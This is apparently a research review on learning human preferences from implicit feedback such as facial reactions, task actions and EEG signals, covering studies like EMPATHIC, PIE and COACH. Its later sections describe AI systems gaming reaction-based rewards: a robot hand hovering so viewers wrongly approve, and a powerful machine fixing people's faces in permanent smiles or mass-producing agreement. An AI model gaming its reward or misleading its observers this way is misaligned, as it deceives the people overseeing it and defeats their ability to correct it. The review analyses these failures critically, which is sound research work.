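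Each person played two games alongside a computer-controlled spaceship. In one game, the ship crossed to the player's side of the screen twice while it still had enemies on its own side. In the other, it crossed only after clearing its own side. Afterwards, 116 players said they preferred the ship that cleared its side first, 50 preferred the one that crossed earlier, and 28 had no preference.

Candon and colleagues tried to predict this answer. They started with a survey that asked players after each game, for example, how competent and how annoying the helper was. They then added 59 numbers per game that summarized facial movements, gaze and head motion, using OpenFace, the same toolkit EMPATHIC used. Some models also received data about the game, such as the final scores, or about the player, such as age and personality. The researchers trained each model on 193 players and tested it on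 the remaining one, repeating this for all 194, so that every prediction was about a person the model had not been trained on.

They measured success by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. Always predicting the late helper gives an F1 of 0.75 for that answer and 0 for the other two, which averages to 0.25. Two kinds of random guessing scored 0.29 and 0.33. The best results for four standard types of classifier were as follows:

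| Classifier | Survey only | Survey and nonverbal data | Best with further context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 (game) |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 (game and player) |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 (game and player) |
| K-nearest neighbors | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 (player) |

Adding nonverbal data to the survey improved three of the four classifiers by 0.03 to 0.06, but the way Candon and colleagues chose these figures makes the gains hard to trust. They had four ways of encoding the survey and 20 ways of encoding the nonverbal data. If they tried every combination, the survey-only score is the best of four and the combined score is the best of 80. Scores vary by chance, so the best of 80 will usually be higher even if the nonverbal data contain nothing useful. They did not check the chosen encodings on a separate group of players,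 which would have shown whether the gains were real, and they report no significance test for the gains.

The top score of 0.60 is also hard to interpret because no model combined the survey with game data while leaving out the nonverbal data. Some or all of the improvement over 0.50 could have come from the game data. No model used nonverbal data alone either, so the study can't show how well an agent could infer preferences just by watching, which is the situation EMPATHIC was built for.

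Candon and colleagues examined which inputs one random forest relied on. The three most important were survey answers: how much the player liked the helper's behavior, how annoying the helper was and how competent it seemed. Two summaries of the nonverbal data came next. One depended mainly on blinking, and the other on raised outer brows and stretched or lowered corners of the mouth. But the players were shooting at the time, so some of these movements may have been reactions to their own play. They also might have blinked less when the screen was crowded, regardless of what they thought of the helper.

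I think the study is modest evidence that facial expressions add information beyond what people say. The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the survey had already asked players how much they liked each helper. Even if facial expressions add little to those answers, they might still be useful to an agent that can't ask.

### Learning from what people do

*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration Based on Explicit and Implicit Human Feedback* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PIE, a system for a robot that makes pizza with a person. The robot fetches ingredients and the person puts them on the pizza. The person gives explicit feedback by pressing buttons to approve or disapprove of the robot's last action. The implicit feedback comes from the person's own work on the pizza, rather than from their reactions as in Candon's earlier work. If someone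 reaches for the cheese before the sauce, the robot takes this as a sign of the order they prefer. PIE doesn't use facial expressions or gestures, so its results aren't direct evidence about faces. It is still relevant because it combines two kinds of evidence about a hidden reward.

Both partners know which pizza they are making, but only the person knows how they want to make it. PIE represents these wishes by a list of eight weights, w. Six concern the order of ingredients, and two concern how many ingredients may be on the shared workspace at once. The reward for an action a in situation s is

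R(s, a) = R_goal(s, a) + γ · w · φ(s, a)

where φ describes the features of the action that the person may care about, and γ here sets how much preferences count compared with finishing the pizza. The person's actions and the robot's have different features but share the same w. Someone who wants the cheese to go on first will add it first and will also want the robot to fetch it first. This assumption lets the robot learn about its own job from watching the person do theirs.

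To judge a set of weights, PIE computes how probable they make the feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice that accepts some actions and rejects others:

P(feedback | w) = Σ exp(β · R(s, a)) over accepted actions / Σ exp(β · R(s, a)) over all available actions

This is the same Boltzmann form that reward-rational choice uses. If the person adds cheese, that is the accepted action, and everything else they could have done is rejected. If they approve of the robot's action, that action is accepted and its alternatives are rejected. Disapproval reverses this.

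Suppose three ingredients are available, β = 1, and cheese is worth 1 more than the others to someone who wants it first. That person adds cheese with probability 0.58, compared with 0.33 for someone with no preference, a ratio of 1.7. If the robot instead fetches sauce, the formula gives a probability of disapproval of 0.79 for someone who wants cheese first and 0.67 for someone with no preference, a ratio of only 1.2. Disapproval is weaker evidence here because it rules out only one of the three options.

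As before, β stands for how reliably people choose the better option, but PIE has a separate β for each kind of feedback. Someone might press buttons carefully but grab whichever container is nearest, which a single β couldn't represent.

PIE then fits several sets of weights, each chosen to maximize the probability of all the feedback received so far, and averages them. EMPATHIC instead multiplies a prior by a likelihood to give each candidate a probability.

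The researchers first ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each and measured the error as the distance between the estimated and true weights, where 0 is a perfect estimate. Averaged over three levels of β, the error was 0.25 with button presses alone, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.15 with both. The setup favored the method because the simulated person chose actions by the same formula that the robot assumed, pressed a button at every step and never pressed the wrong one. In another simulation, giving the robot a wrong value of β for the person's actions significantly increased the error.

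Candon and colleagues then ran a study with 21 people, most of them students, who each made three pizzas with a real robot arm. Participants chose their preferences from a list, and the experimenters checked that participants understood what they had chosen. The robot didn't adapt to participants during the session. It planned only for the finished pizza, and the researchers ran PIE on the recordings afterwards.

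| Feedback | Error, simulation | Error, real users | Robot actions that conflict with the best choice, real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's actions | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

The last column shows how often a robot acting on the estimated weights would have failed to choose the best action. For real users, the type of feedback had no significant overall effect on the error (p = 0.07), and the researchers advise caution. Combining both kinds of feedback gave the lowest error, but actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts. The errors were several times larger than in the simulation, partly because people made three pizzas instead of ten.

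Button presses did worst on both measures, which gives some support to the idea that people reveal preferences without trying to teach. But choosing an ingredient directly expresses a preference about ingredients. A grimace at a robot is a less direct sign of what the person wants, and PIE would need a learned model like EMPATHIC's reaction mapping to use it.

### Rewards from brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it in an electroencephalogram (EEG), so it might provide feedback even when a person's face doesn't move. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* used these responses to train a simulated robot arm.

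A network estimated the probability p that a stretch of EEG contained an error response. The researchers tested it on each of 12 people after training it on the other 11. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some. The arm received 1 − p as an extra reward, on top of a reward for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% without the extra reward and 54% with a detailed reward written by the designers. The paper describes 39% and 54% as comparable, which somewhat overstates how well the method did.

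The brain signals came from a public dataset of people watching a different, real robot. The researchers replayed the recorded signals while the simulated arm was learning, so the people whose brain activity trained the arm never saw it move.

This makes the result hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched recordings to the arm's movements. If a program played an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong, the program could already identify wrong movements, and the EEG only added noise to that information. If the recordings played regardless of what the arm did, they contained no information about its movements. In the first case, the experiment shows that an arm can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, which is useful. The experiment doesn't show in either case that an arm can learn from someone who is watching it.

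Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same dataset for a similar task and varied the weight α of the decoded signal:

| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

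Giving the signal a moderate weight helped, but a high weight hurt. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavily weighted signal made the arm too cautious, which would fit the low number of collisions at α = 0.5. They also write that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but in their figures α = 0.3 was the only weight up to 0.4 that did. The results varied so much between runs that most of these differences could be noise.

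The earlier paper found the opposite pattern, with the best results at its highest weight, 0.7. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues changed the reward formula from 1 − p to 0.5 − p. When the decoder estimates an 80% chance that the arm has made a mistake, the newer formula gives a penalty of 0.3, while the older one still gives a bonus of 0.2. The second study also trained the arm for longer.

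Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same experiment as the earlier paper, with the same replayed recordings, so it doesn't count as a replication. A simple control would help more than another run. The researchers could shuffle the decoded rewards so that they no longer corresponded to the arm's movements, then check whether the arm still learned faster than it did from the task reward alone.

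## What if people react to surprise rather than reward?

A person can look pleased because something good has happened, or because something bad has turned out better than they feared. Suppose the Robotaxi bus is heading for a parked car but swerves and hits a roadblock instead. An observer who expected to lose $5 has lost only $1, so they may look relieved. Another observer, who expected to gain $6, may look dismayed when the bus turns away from a passenger and hits the same roadblock. Psychologists call the difference between the actual and expected outcomes a prediction error.

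| Expected | Happened | Reward | Prediction error | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car (−5) | Roadblock | −1 | −1 − (−5) = +4 | Relief |
| Passenger (+6) | Roadblock | −1 | −1 − 6 = −7 | Dismay |

A reaction mapping that ignores expectations treats the first face as evidence that roadblocks are good and the second as evidence that they are bad, even though the roadblock was worth −1 both times.

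It is hard to tell from EMPATHIC's recordings whether people react to reward or to surprise. The bus pursued each kind of object about equally often, and if it also hit them equally often, its collisions were worth 0 on average. For an observer who expected that average, the prediction error equaled the reward. The two differ once the bus improves, as it should in a live session. If the observer now expects +5 from each collision, the prediction error is only +1 for a pickup and −6 for a roadblock. A network trained on reactions to a bad driver might then underrate the pickups.

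Cui and colleagues assume that recent and anticipated events shape reactions but that changing expectations do not, and they suggest modeling expectations in future work. To limit the problem, they let observers drive the bus in a practice session, so that people wouldn't still be learning the game while being filmed. Observers got no practice before the live sessions, which were the only ones in which the bus changed its driving.

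### Happiness and prediction error

Experiments with gambles show that feelings depend on expectations. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), people made risky choices for money and repeatedly rated their current happiness. Recent expectations and prediction errors explained the ratings, but the amount people had earned so far did not. The model held up in a replication with 18,420 people. FORRT's atlas lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

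*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, which uses the same model, writes it as

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over trials j up to the current trial, t. CR is a safe reward the person chose, EV is the average return of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the gamble's prediction error. The w's are weights, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes older trials count less.

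For a single gamble with outcome r, the last two terms are w₂EV + w₃(r − EV), which equals w₃r − (w₃ − w₂)EV. If the two weights are equal, the expectation cancels and only the outcome matters. If w₃ is larger, a high expectation makes the same outcome less pleasant. With invented weights of w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 1, the roadblock raises happiness by 1.5 for the observer who expected a parked car and lowers it by 4 for the observer who expected a passenger. So people can care about the reward itself and still react to the same roadblock in opposite ways.

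In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, which varied at random, and people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. They considered both the odds and the prizes when choosing, but their happiness depended mainly on whether they won and how likely they had thought a win was. Prediction errors about winning explained their happiness better than prediction errors about the size of the reward.

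An observer of the Robotaxi bus similarly knows what each object is worth but has to learn how the bus drives. If their feelings also depend more on whether the bus succeeds than on how much money is at stake, their face may show little difference between losing $1 and losing $5. That would fit the similar timing of gestures around the two kinds of crash. But participants in these experiments rated their happiness, and feelings and faces are only loosely related, so the results don't show how much expectations change facial expressions.

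### Feedback that depends on past behavior

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested how people judge the same move after seeing different behavior. Online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. They rated each step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

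The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two episodes, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, so all three groups saw the same first step. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on that step.

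| Earlier behavior | Change in third episode | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the step, while the others tended to punish it. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage function:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

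Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π. V^π(s) is the expected return if it follows π from s onward. The advantage is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior. It is close to a prediction error for someone who has watched the agent long enough to know what it usually does.

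The advantage function explains the praise for the bad dog, but not the feedback for the alright dog. A dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, so workers should have left the slider in the middle. Instead, they gave this dog the most negative feedback, although the difference from the good dog was not statistically significant. They may have compared the dog with the ideal route as well as with its past behavior, or lost patience after seeing the same detour three times.

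These workers were also teaching on purpose. Praising a dog that has been performing badly for a mediocre route is a sensible way to encourage progress, and someone can do it without feeling pleased or surprised. The experiment shows that deliberate feedback depends on the agent's past behavior, but not whether an involuntary frown does too.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea. Positive feedback makes the last action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely:

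Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate, f is the feedback, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps actions from getting extra weight just because they are common. When an action becomes routine and the trainer stops praising it, f is zero and the policy stays the same. But a TAMER agent, which tries to predict the feedback, can unlearn a good action when the praise fades.

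COACH avoids the roadblock contradiction because it only makes a move more or less likely, without inferring what a roadblock is worth. But it learns no reward function to plan with, so what it learns doesn't carry over to a new map in the way that a ranking does. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can perform poorly whether trainers give feedback based on reward, on the right policy or on advantage. The paper proposes a variant and proves that it converges for all three.

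### Reactions that fade

The two datasets in *REACT* allow a more direct look at faces. In the first, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot stayed on its own side of the screen in games 1 and 2. In games 3 and 4 it crossed to the player's side three times to help, and in games 5 and 6 it crossed once, after clearing its own side. The researchers roughly measured expressiveness by adding up the strength of all the player's facial action units during each visit.

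Players were more expressive during every visit in games 3 and 4 than during the visits in games 5 and 6. This comparison is hard to interpret because the later visits came at a different point in the game. Candon (2026) also notes, in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, that the robot reminded players to give feedback in games 3 and 4. Those reminders could have made players' faces livelier. A better comparison is between the first visit in game 3 and the third visit in game 4, when the robot was using the same strategy. Players were more expressive during the game 3 visit, which suggests that they got used to the robot's help.

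In the second dataset, 40 people each sat for six photographs taken by a robot called Shutter. Before each photograph, the robot performed four actions, such as telling a joke, changing its pose or telling the person to smile. People became slightly less expressive over the 24 actions, but the correlations between expressiveness and an action's position in the session were low. Within each set of four actions, people became more expressive as the photograph approached, probably in part because they were posing for the camera.

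Both datasets are consistent with the idea that people react less to familiar events, but boredom and tiredness would also weaken reactions. Adding up facial movements measures only how much a face moves, so it can't show whether an event that once pleased someone later disappoints them.

If reactions fade, so that a tenth crash draws only a faint frown, the network should output probabilities close to the training frequencies, and a reward-ranking agent would learn little from that crash. If reactions reverse, so that a roadblock draws a look of relief, the agent would learn something false. REACT provides some evidence of fading but none of reversal.

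### Trying to predict surprise

Cui and colleagues tried to train networks on several quantities other than reward, including one they called surprise. They calculated these for each move in the recordings:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q-value | The move's reward plus the return expected afterwards |
| Optimality | 1 if the move was the best available, otherwise 0 |
| Advantage | The move's Q-value minus the return expected from that position |
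| Surprise | The Q-value under the bus's actual policy minus the Q-value under the best policy |

They calculated Q-values and advantages twice, once for the best policy and once for the one the bus actually followed. They estimated the returns by simulating many continuations of the game from each point.

All of these networks overfitted. As soon as their loss on the training video began to fall, their loss on other video began to rise, and that second loss never got below what always predicting the average would achieve. Cui and colleagues mainly blame the near-identical video of neighboring steps, a problem they call time-aliasing. If the bus makes a wrong turn and then a correct one, the network has to output 0 for the first move and 1 for the second from almost the same frames. A network can reduce its training loss by memorizing tiny differences between these frames, but those differences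 don't help with new video.

The team also mentions that its calculations treated the game as endless, although each real episode stopped after 200 moves. Near the end of an episode, the labels therefore included rewards that the observer would never receive.

The failure is very weak evidence about whether people react to surprise, partly because of how the team defined surprise. Both Q-values in the definition include the reward for the current move, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. If the bus hits a parked car, the $5 loss doesn't directly affect the "surprise". The definition measures only the difference between how well the bus is likely to drive from then on and how well it could drive. That difference might annoy an observer, but it isn't the gap between what they expected and what they saw.

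The same recordings allow a better test. A researcher could sort the collisions with roadblocks by whether the bus had just been heading for a passenger, a roadblock or a parked car. If facial expressions depend only on reward, they should look alike in all three groups. If they depend on prediction error, people should look more pleased when the bus had been heading for a parked car than when it had been heading for a passenger. Using only collisions would largely avoid the time-aliasing problem, and the bus's changes of target should provide enough swerves for a rough comparison. Cui and colleagues made the bus change targets partly to violate people's expectations, but they don't report a comparison of this kind.

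### How people interpret emotions

People take expectations into account when they interpret each other. *Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015) presents a mathematical model of how they do this. In the model, an outcome causes an emotion, which causes a facial expression. Observers can reason forward from outcome to emotion, or use Bayes' rule to reason backward.

In the first experiment, 100 online participants watched a stick figure spin a wheel with three cash prizes and rated how strongly he felt eight emotions. The researchers tested seven features of the spin as predictors of these ratings, including how close the figure had come to another prize. They kept three: the amount won, the prediction error and the size of the prediction error regardless of its sign. For happiness, the model is

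happiness = c₀ + c₁ · win + c₂ · PE + c₃ · |PE| + noise

PE, the prediction error, is the amount won minus the wheel's expected value, and the c's are weights fitted to the ratings. Including |PE| lets disappointments count for more than pleasant surprises of the same size. If two figures each win $60, but one wheel pays $40 on average and the other $80, the first figure has a prediction error of +20 and the second −20. Participants would tend to rate the first as happier.

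The second experiment reversed the task. A gray square hid where the wheel had stopped, and 122 new participants saw only how happy, sad or disappointed the figure was. They then judged how likely each prize was. The model calculated the same probabilities:

P(outcome | emotions) ∝ P(emotions | outcome) · P(outcome)

The first factor came from the earlier ratings and the second from the size of each section of the wheel. The researchers fitted only one new number, for noise. The model's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.81. Judgments from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.90, so the model was not far from the best possible score.

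A third experiment, with 465 participants, added computer-generated faces. Each person saw only the prize on some trials, only the face on others, and both on the rest, with prizes and faces paired at random. On the trials that showed both, participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with a model that combined the prize and the face, 0.73 with one that used only the face, and 0.69 with one that used only the prize.

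These results concern what people think others feel. Real winners might make quite different faces from the ones participants expected. The wheels also displayed the odds, so participants didn't have to work out what the figure expected, whereas an agent watching a person usually has to infer the person's expectations too.

In a doctoral thesis, Houlihan (2022) studied a less transparent situation, a televised high-stakes game in which two players each choose to split a prize or try to steal it. A player who splits may feel joyful or cheated, depending on what the other player does. Houlihan found that people's guesses about how a player was likely to feel shaped how they interpreted the player's expression, and that a Bayesian model with no fitted parameters reproduced surprising patterns in their judgments. A player's choice gives some indication of what they expected and wanted. EMPATHIC's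 observers make no such choices, so the agent would have to estimate their expectations from what the observers have seen the bus do.

### Inferring reward and expectation together

The same reasoning can be added to the Robotaxi update. Let q be the object the bus hit, x the reaction and h what the observer had seen the bus do up to that point. Let e be the object that the observer expected the bus to hit. The agent now calculates a joint posterior over the ranking m and the expectation e:

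P(m, e | q, x, h) ∝ P(x | m(q), m(e)) · P(e | h) · P(m)

The first factor is the probability of the reaction, given the value of the object the bus hit and the value of the object the observer expected it to hit. The second is the probability of that expectation, given the bus's behavior. This assumes that the observer's wishes don't affect their predictions, which would be false for an optimist. The agent finds the probability of a ranking alone by adding the joint probabilities for all possible expectations.

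Suppose people look relieved 80% of the time when an outcome is better than expected, 20% when it is worse and 50% when it is the same, and look dismayed the rest of the time. The bus hits two roadblocks. The first time, the observer expected a parked car and looks relieved. The second time, they expected a passenger and look dismayed.

If the agent knows what the observer expected, it can treat each reaction as a comparison between two objects. The relief favors, by 4 to 1, rankings that put roadblocks above parked cars, and the dismay favors, by the same factor, rankings that put passengers above roadblocks. Only the true ranking meets both conditions.

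This table compares that result with two others. The reward-only update uses assumed network outputs of 0.6 for +6 and 0.2 for each negative value when the reaction is relief, and 0.1 for +6 and 0.45 for each negative value when it is dismay. In the last column, the agent considers all three objects equally likely to have been the expected one.

| Ranking, best to worst | Reward only | Expectation known | Expectation unknown |
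|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, roadblock, parked car | 0.188 | 0.485 | 0.187 |
| Passenger, parked car, roadblock | 0.188 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Roadblock, passenger, parked car | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Roadblock, parked car, passenger | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Parked car, passenger, roadblock | 0.188 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Parked car, roadblock, passenger | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.187 |

With the reward-only update, the two reactions largely cancel, and four rankings tie for first. An agent given the expectations assigns almost half the probability to the true ranking after only two events. The relief also helps distinguish roadblocks from parked cars, the pair for which EMPATHIC's evidence is weakest. If people react to surprise, a last-moment swerve from one bad object to another could be especially informative.

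The last column shows that adding expectations to the model makes the ranking harder to infer. An agent that doesn't know what the observer expected can attribute the dismay to roadblocks being terrible, or to their being merely worse than the passenger the observer was hoping for. Each reaction has 6 × 3 = 18 possible explanations instead of six. The true ranking ends up tied with its exact reverse, and both are barely above their starting probability of 0.167.

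The extra calculation is manageable. Ten events have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of expectations, but if each expectation depends only on what the bus has done, the agent can add up the three possibilities for one event at a time. The main drawback is that each reaction carries less information, so the agent needs more reactions.

The agent can recover much of the loss if it has a rough idea of what the observer expected. If it assigns a probability of 80% to the object the observer really expected and 10% to each of the others, the true ranking gets a probability of 0.389. In Robotaxi, the agent should often be able to guess that well from the map and the direction of the bus. But a confident wrong guess can be as bad as ignoring expectations. If the agent is sure that the observer expected a passenger both times, it takes the relief as evidence that roadblocks are better than passengers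 and the dismay as evidence that they are worse. The two cancel exactly, leaving all six rankings at 0.167.

The agent would also need to learn how reactions depend on both the value of the outcome and the value the person expected, instead of on the outcome alone. Three possible outcomes and three possible expectations make nine pairs, and EMPATHIC's 17 observers provided barely enough data for three outcomes. A simpler model could assume that reactions depend only on the difference between the two values, but it would be wrong for people who react partly to the outcome itself.

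### What remains ambiguous

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) examines when an agent can recover what a person values from feedback that depends on the person's beliefs. In one example from earlier research, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball, so they approved. An agent that takes this approval at face value learns that hovering is good, but if it knew what the people believed, it could learn that grasping is good.

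Their theory describes behavior by its features, such as how many passengers, roadblocks and parked cars the bus hits. The person has a value R(ω) for each feature ω. The true value of some behavior ξ depends on how much of each feature it contains, written λ(ξ), while the person's feedback on an observation o depends on how much they believe it contains, written ε(o):

True value: G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

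Feedback: G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) · R(ω)

If the agent knows ε, it can look for values R that fit the feedback. Several may fit, but the ambiguity is harmless if they all give every possible behavior the same true value. Lang and Forré then call the belief model complete. For example, the model is complete if the agent can build every combination of features possible in the environment by adding, subtracting and scaling the combinations the person believes in across all observations.

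The theory concerns beliefs about what has happened, but it can also describe surprise if each observation is what the person saw minus what they expected. If they expected a parked car and saw a roadblock, the observation is "plus one roadblock, minus one parked car", and the feedback is −1 + 5 = 4. If they expected a passenger instead, the feedback is −1 − 6 = −7. These are the prediction errors from the start of this section.

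If the observer always expects one of the three objects, each reaction depends on the value of the object hit minus the value of the object expected. Raising all three values by the same amount therefore leaves the feedback unchanged. Values of +12, +5 and +1 would produce the same reactions as +6, −1 and −5, although a bus should hit everything in the first case and only passengers in the second. Reactions to surprise alone can reveal the ranking and the gaps between the values, but not which objects are worth hitting.

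This ambiguity disappears if the observer expects an empty street but the bus hits a roadblock that has just appeared. Nothing is subtracted from the reward, so the feedback is −1 under the true values and +5 under the alternative. Such events should happen occasionally in Robotaxi, because new objects appear on random squares. A designer who wanted to learn each object's value, and not only the order, could make these events more frequent. The ambiguity also disappears if people react partly to the reward itself and the agent knows how much reward and surprise each contribute to the reaction.

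All of this assumes that the agent knows the person's beliefs exactly and receives their feedback as accurate numbers, but it can't get either from a face. Lang and Forré relax the first assumption. They show that the agent can use a broader model in place of the true one if the broader model is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They propose building such models from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this on people.

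For Robotaxi, a covering model might allow observers to base their expectations on the bus's direction, its recent average or hope. Including more possibilities makes the model more likely to cover the truth, but also makes it harder to narrow the values down to one answer.

### Reactions to something else

People sometimes react to things unrelated to the agent. EMPATHIC's observers sat in an isolated room with only the bus to watch, but someone at home might frown at a message, a noise or their own mistake.

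If such distractions happen at random, an agent can allow for them. If it assumes that 20% of reactions concern something else and that all three rewards were equally common in training, it can multiply each of the network's outputs by 0.8 and add 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067. In the earlier example of someone who grimaced at their phone during a pickup, the network gave −5 a probability of 0.60 and +6 a probability of 0.01, a ratio of 60 to 1. The adjustment reduces this ratio to about 7 to 1. It also weakens the evidence from reactions that do concern the reward, so the agent still needs three ordinary pickups to outweigh the grimace, compared with four before.

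Distractions are more harmful when they coincide with the agent's actions. In a game, for example, an agent might come to help whenever the player is in trouble. The player frowns because they are losing, but the agent sees a frown nearly every time it helps and infers that the player dislikes help. More data would only strengthen this mistaken inference, because the frowns and the help do occur together.

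To separate the two, an agent needs a record of what is happening to the person, which the computer can provide in Space Invaders. Candon plots a player's facial movements next to the times when the player or the helper destroyed an enemy or lost a life. With this information, an agent could compare visits during which the player was doing equally well, or give less weight to a grimace that came just after the player's own ship exploded. Of the two REACT datasets, only the Space Invaders one includes the person's own actions. A robot in a kitchen would have to detect events such as its owner burning a finger on its own.

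## What happens when an agent optimises for reactions?

If an agent is rewarded for smiles, it can earn them by doing what people want or by making people smile some other way. This problem is older than EMPATHIC. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed a two-stage approach to building machines that care about people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machine's behavior and unhappiness would discourage it.

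Hibbard preferred this to fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer would. He also warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number. For example, a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He thought machines should instead resemble a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention to those who need it.

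### The smiley-face dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, criticized the proposal in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Hibbard (2006) argued in a mailing-list reply, *Re: Two draft papers*, that engineers who could build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. He also objected that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with a failed army experiment on neural networks and had ignored a revised version from 2004.

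Yudkowsky (2008) replied with two arguments in *Magical Categories*. The first is that training examples can fit more than one concept, so they don't determine which one a machine will learn. Suppose the training pictures show human smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Both "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile, including a molecular one" fit these pictures. Hibbard knows that a molecular smiley face shouldn't count because he knows what he wants the machine to do, and the pictures don't contain that knowledge.

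If the recognizer that supplies the machine's reward scores pictures highly, the machine has no incentive to correct it, even though Hibbard is probably right that a superintelligence could tell a person from a picture.

In his second argument, Yudkowsky assumes a recognizer that agrees with Hibbard about every human facial expression. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile and make copies of them. More accurate recognition wouldn't prevent this. Hibbard could add voices and body language, as he always intended, but a powerful machine could presumably control those too.

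In Hibbard's 2004 revision, the machine keeps learning what happiness looks like. Agreement from the people it currently recognizes reinforces what it learns. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could mass-produce things that agree with it. The revision would at least let people correct a machine that isn't yet powerful enough to replace them.

Hibbard remained optimistic. In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he argued that people learn what others value by being close to them for a long time, so machines much more intelligent than people should be able to learn it too. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer the second argument, because a machine can know exactly what people value and still pursue smiles.

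### When a smile is evidence

Hibbard's machine treats a person's reaction as reward, whereas EMPATHIC's agent uses it as evidence about which objects the person wants the bus to hit. Hibbard's machine is therefore rewarded even for a forced smile, but an agent trying to infer the person's wishes learns nothing about them from a smile it knows was forced.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let m be a reward ranking, a the agent's action and x the person's reaction. Before acting, the agent can work out the posterior it would have after each possible reaction and average these, weighted by how likely it thinks each reaction is:

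Σₓ P(x | a) · P(m | x, a) = Σₓ P(x | m, a) · P(m) = P(m)

The first step applies Bayes' rule to each term, assuming that the choice of action alone reveals nothing about the ranking. The second step holds because the probabilities of all possible reactions sum to 1. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the bus is about to hit a roadblock. Under a uniform prior, the probability that roadblocks are worth +6 is 1/3. Suppose also that observers look pleased after 60% of good events and 20% of bad ones (these percentages are invented).

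| Reaction | Probability of this reaction | Probability that roadblocks are worth +6 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Not pleased | 2/3 | 0.2 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is 1/3 · 0.6 + 2/3 · 0.2 = 1/3. The agent expects to learn from the reaction, but it can't expect to become more convinced that roadblocks are good.

Now suppose the agent can tell a joke right after the collision, and that 90% of observers then look pleased whatever the bus hit. An agent that knows this learns nothing from a pleased look, so its probability stays at 1/3 and the joke has only destroyed evidence the agent could have used.

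### Where the protection ends

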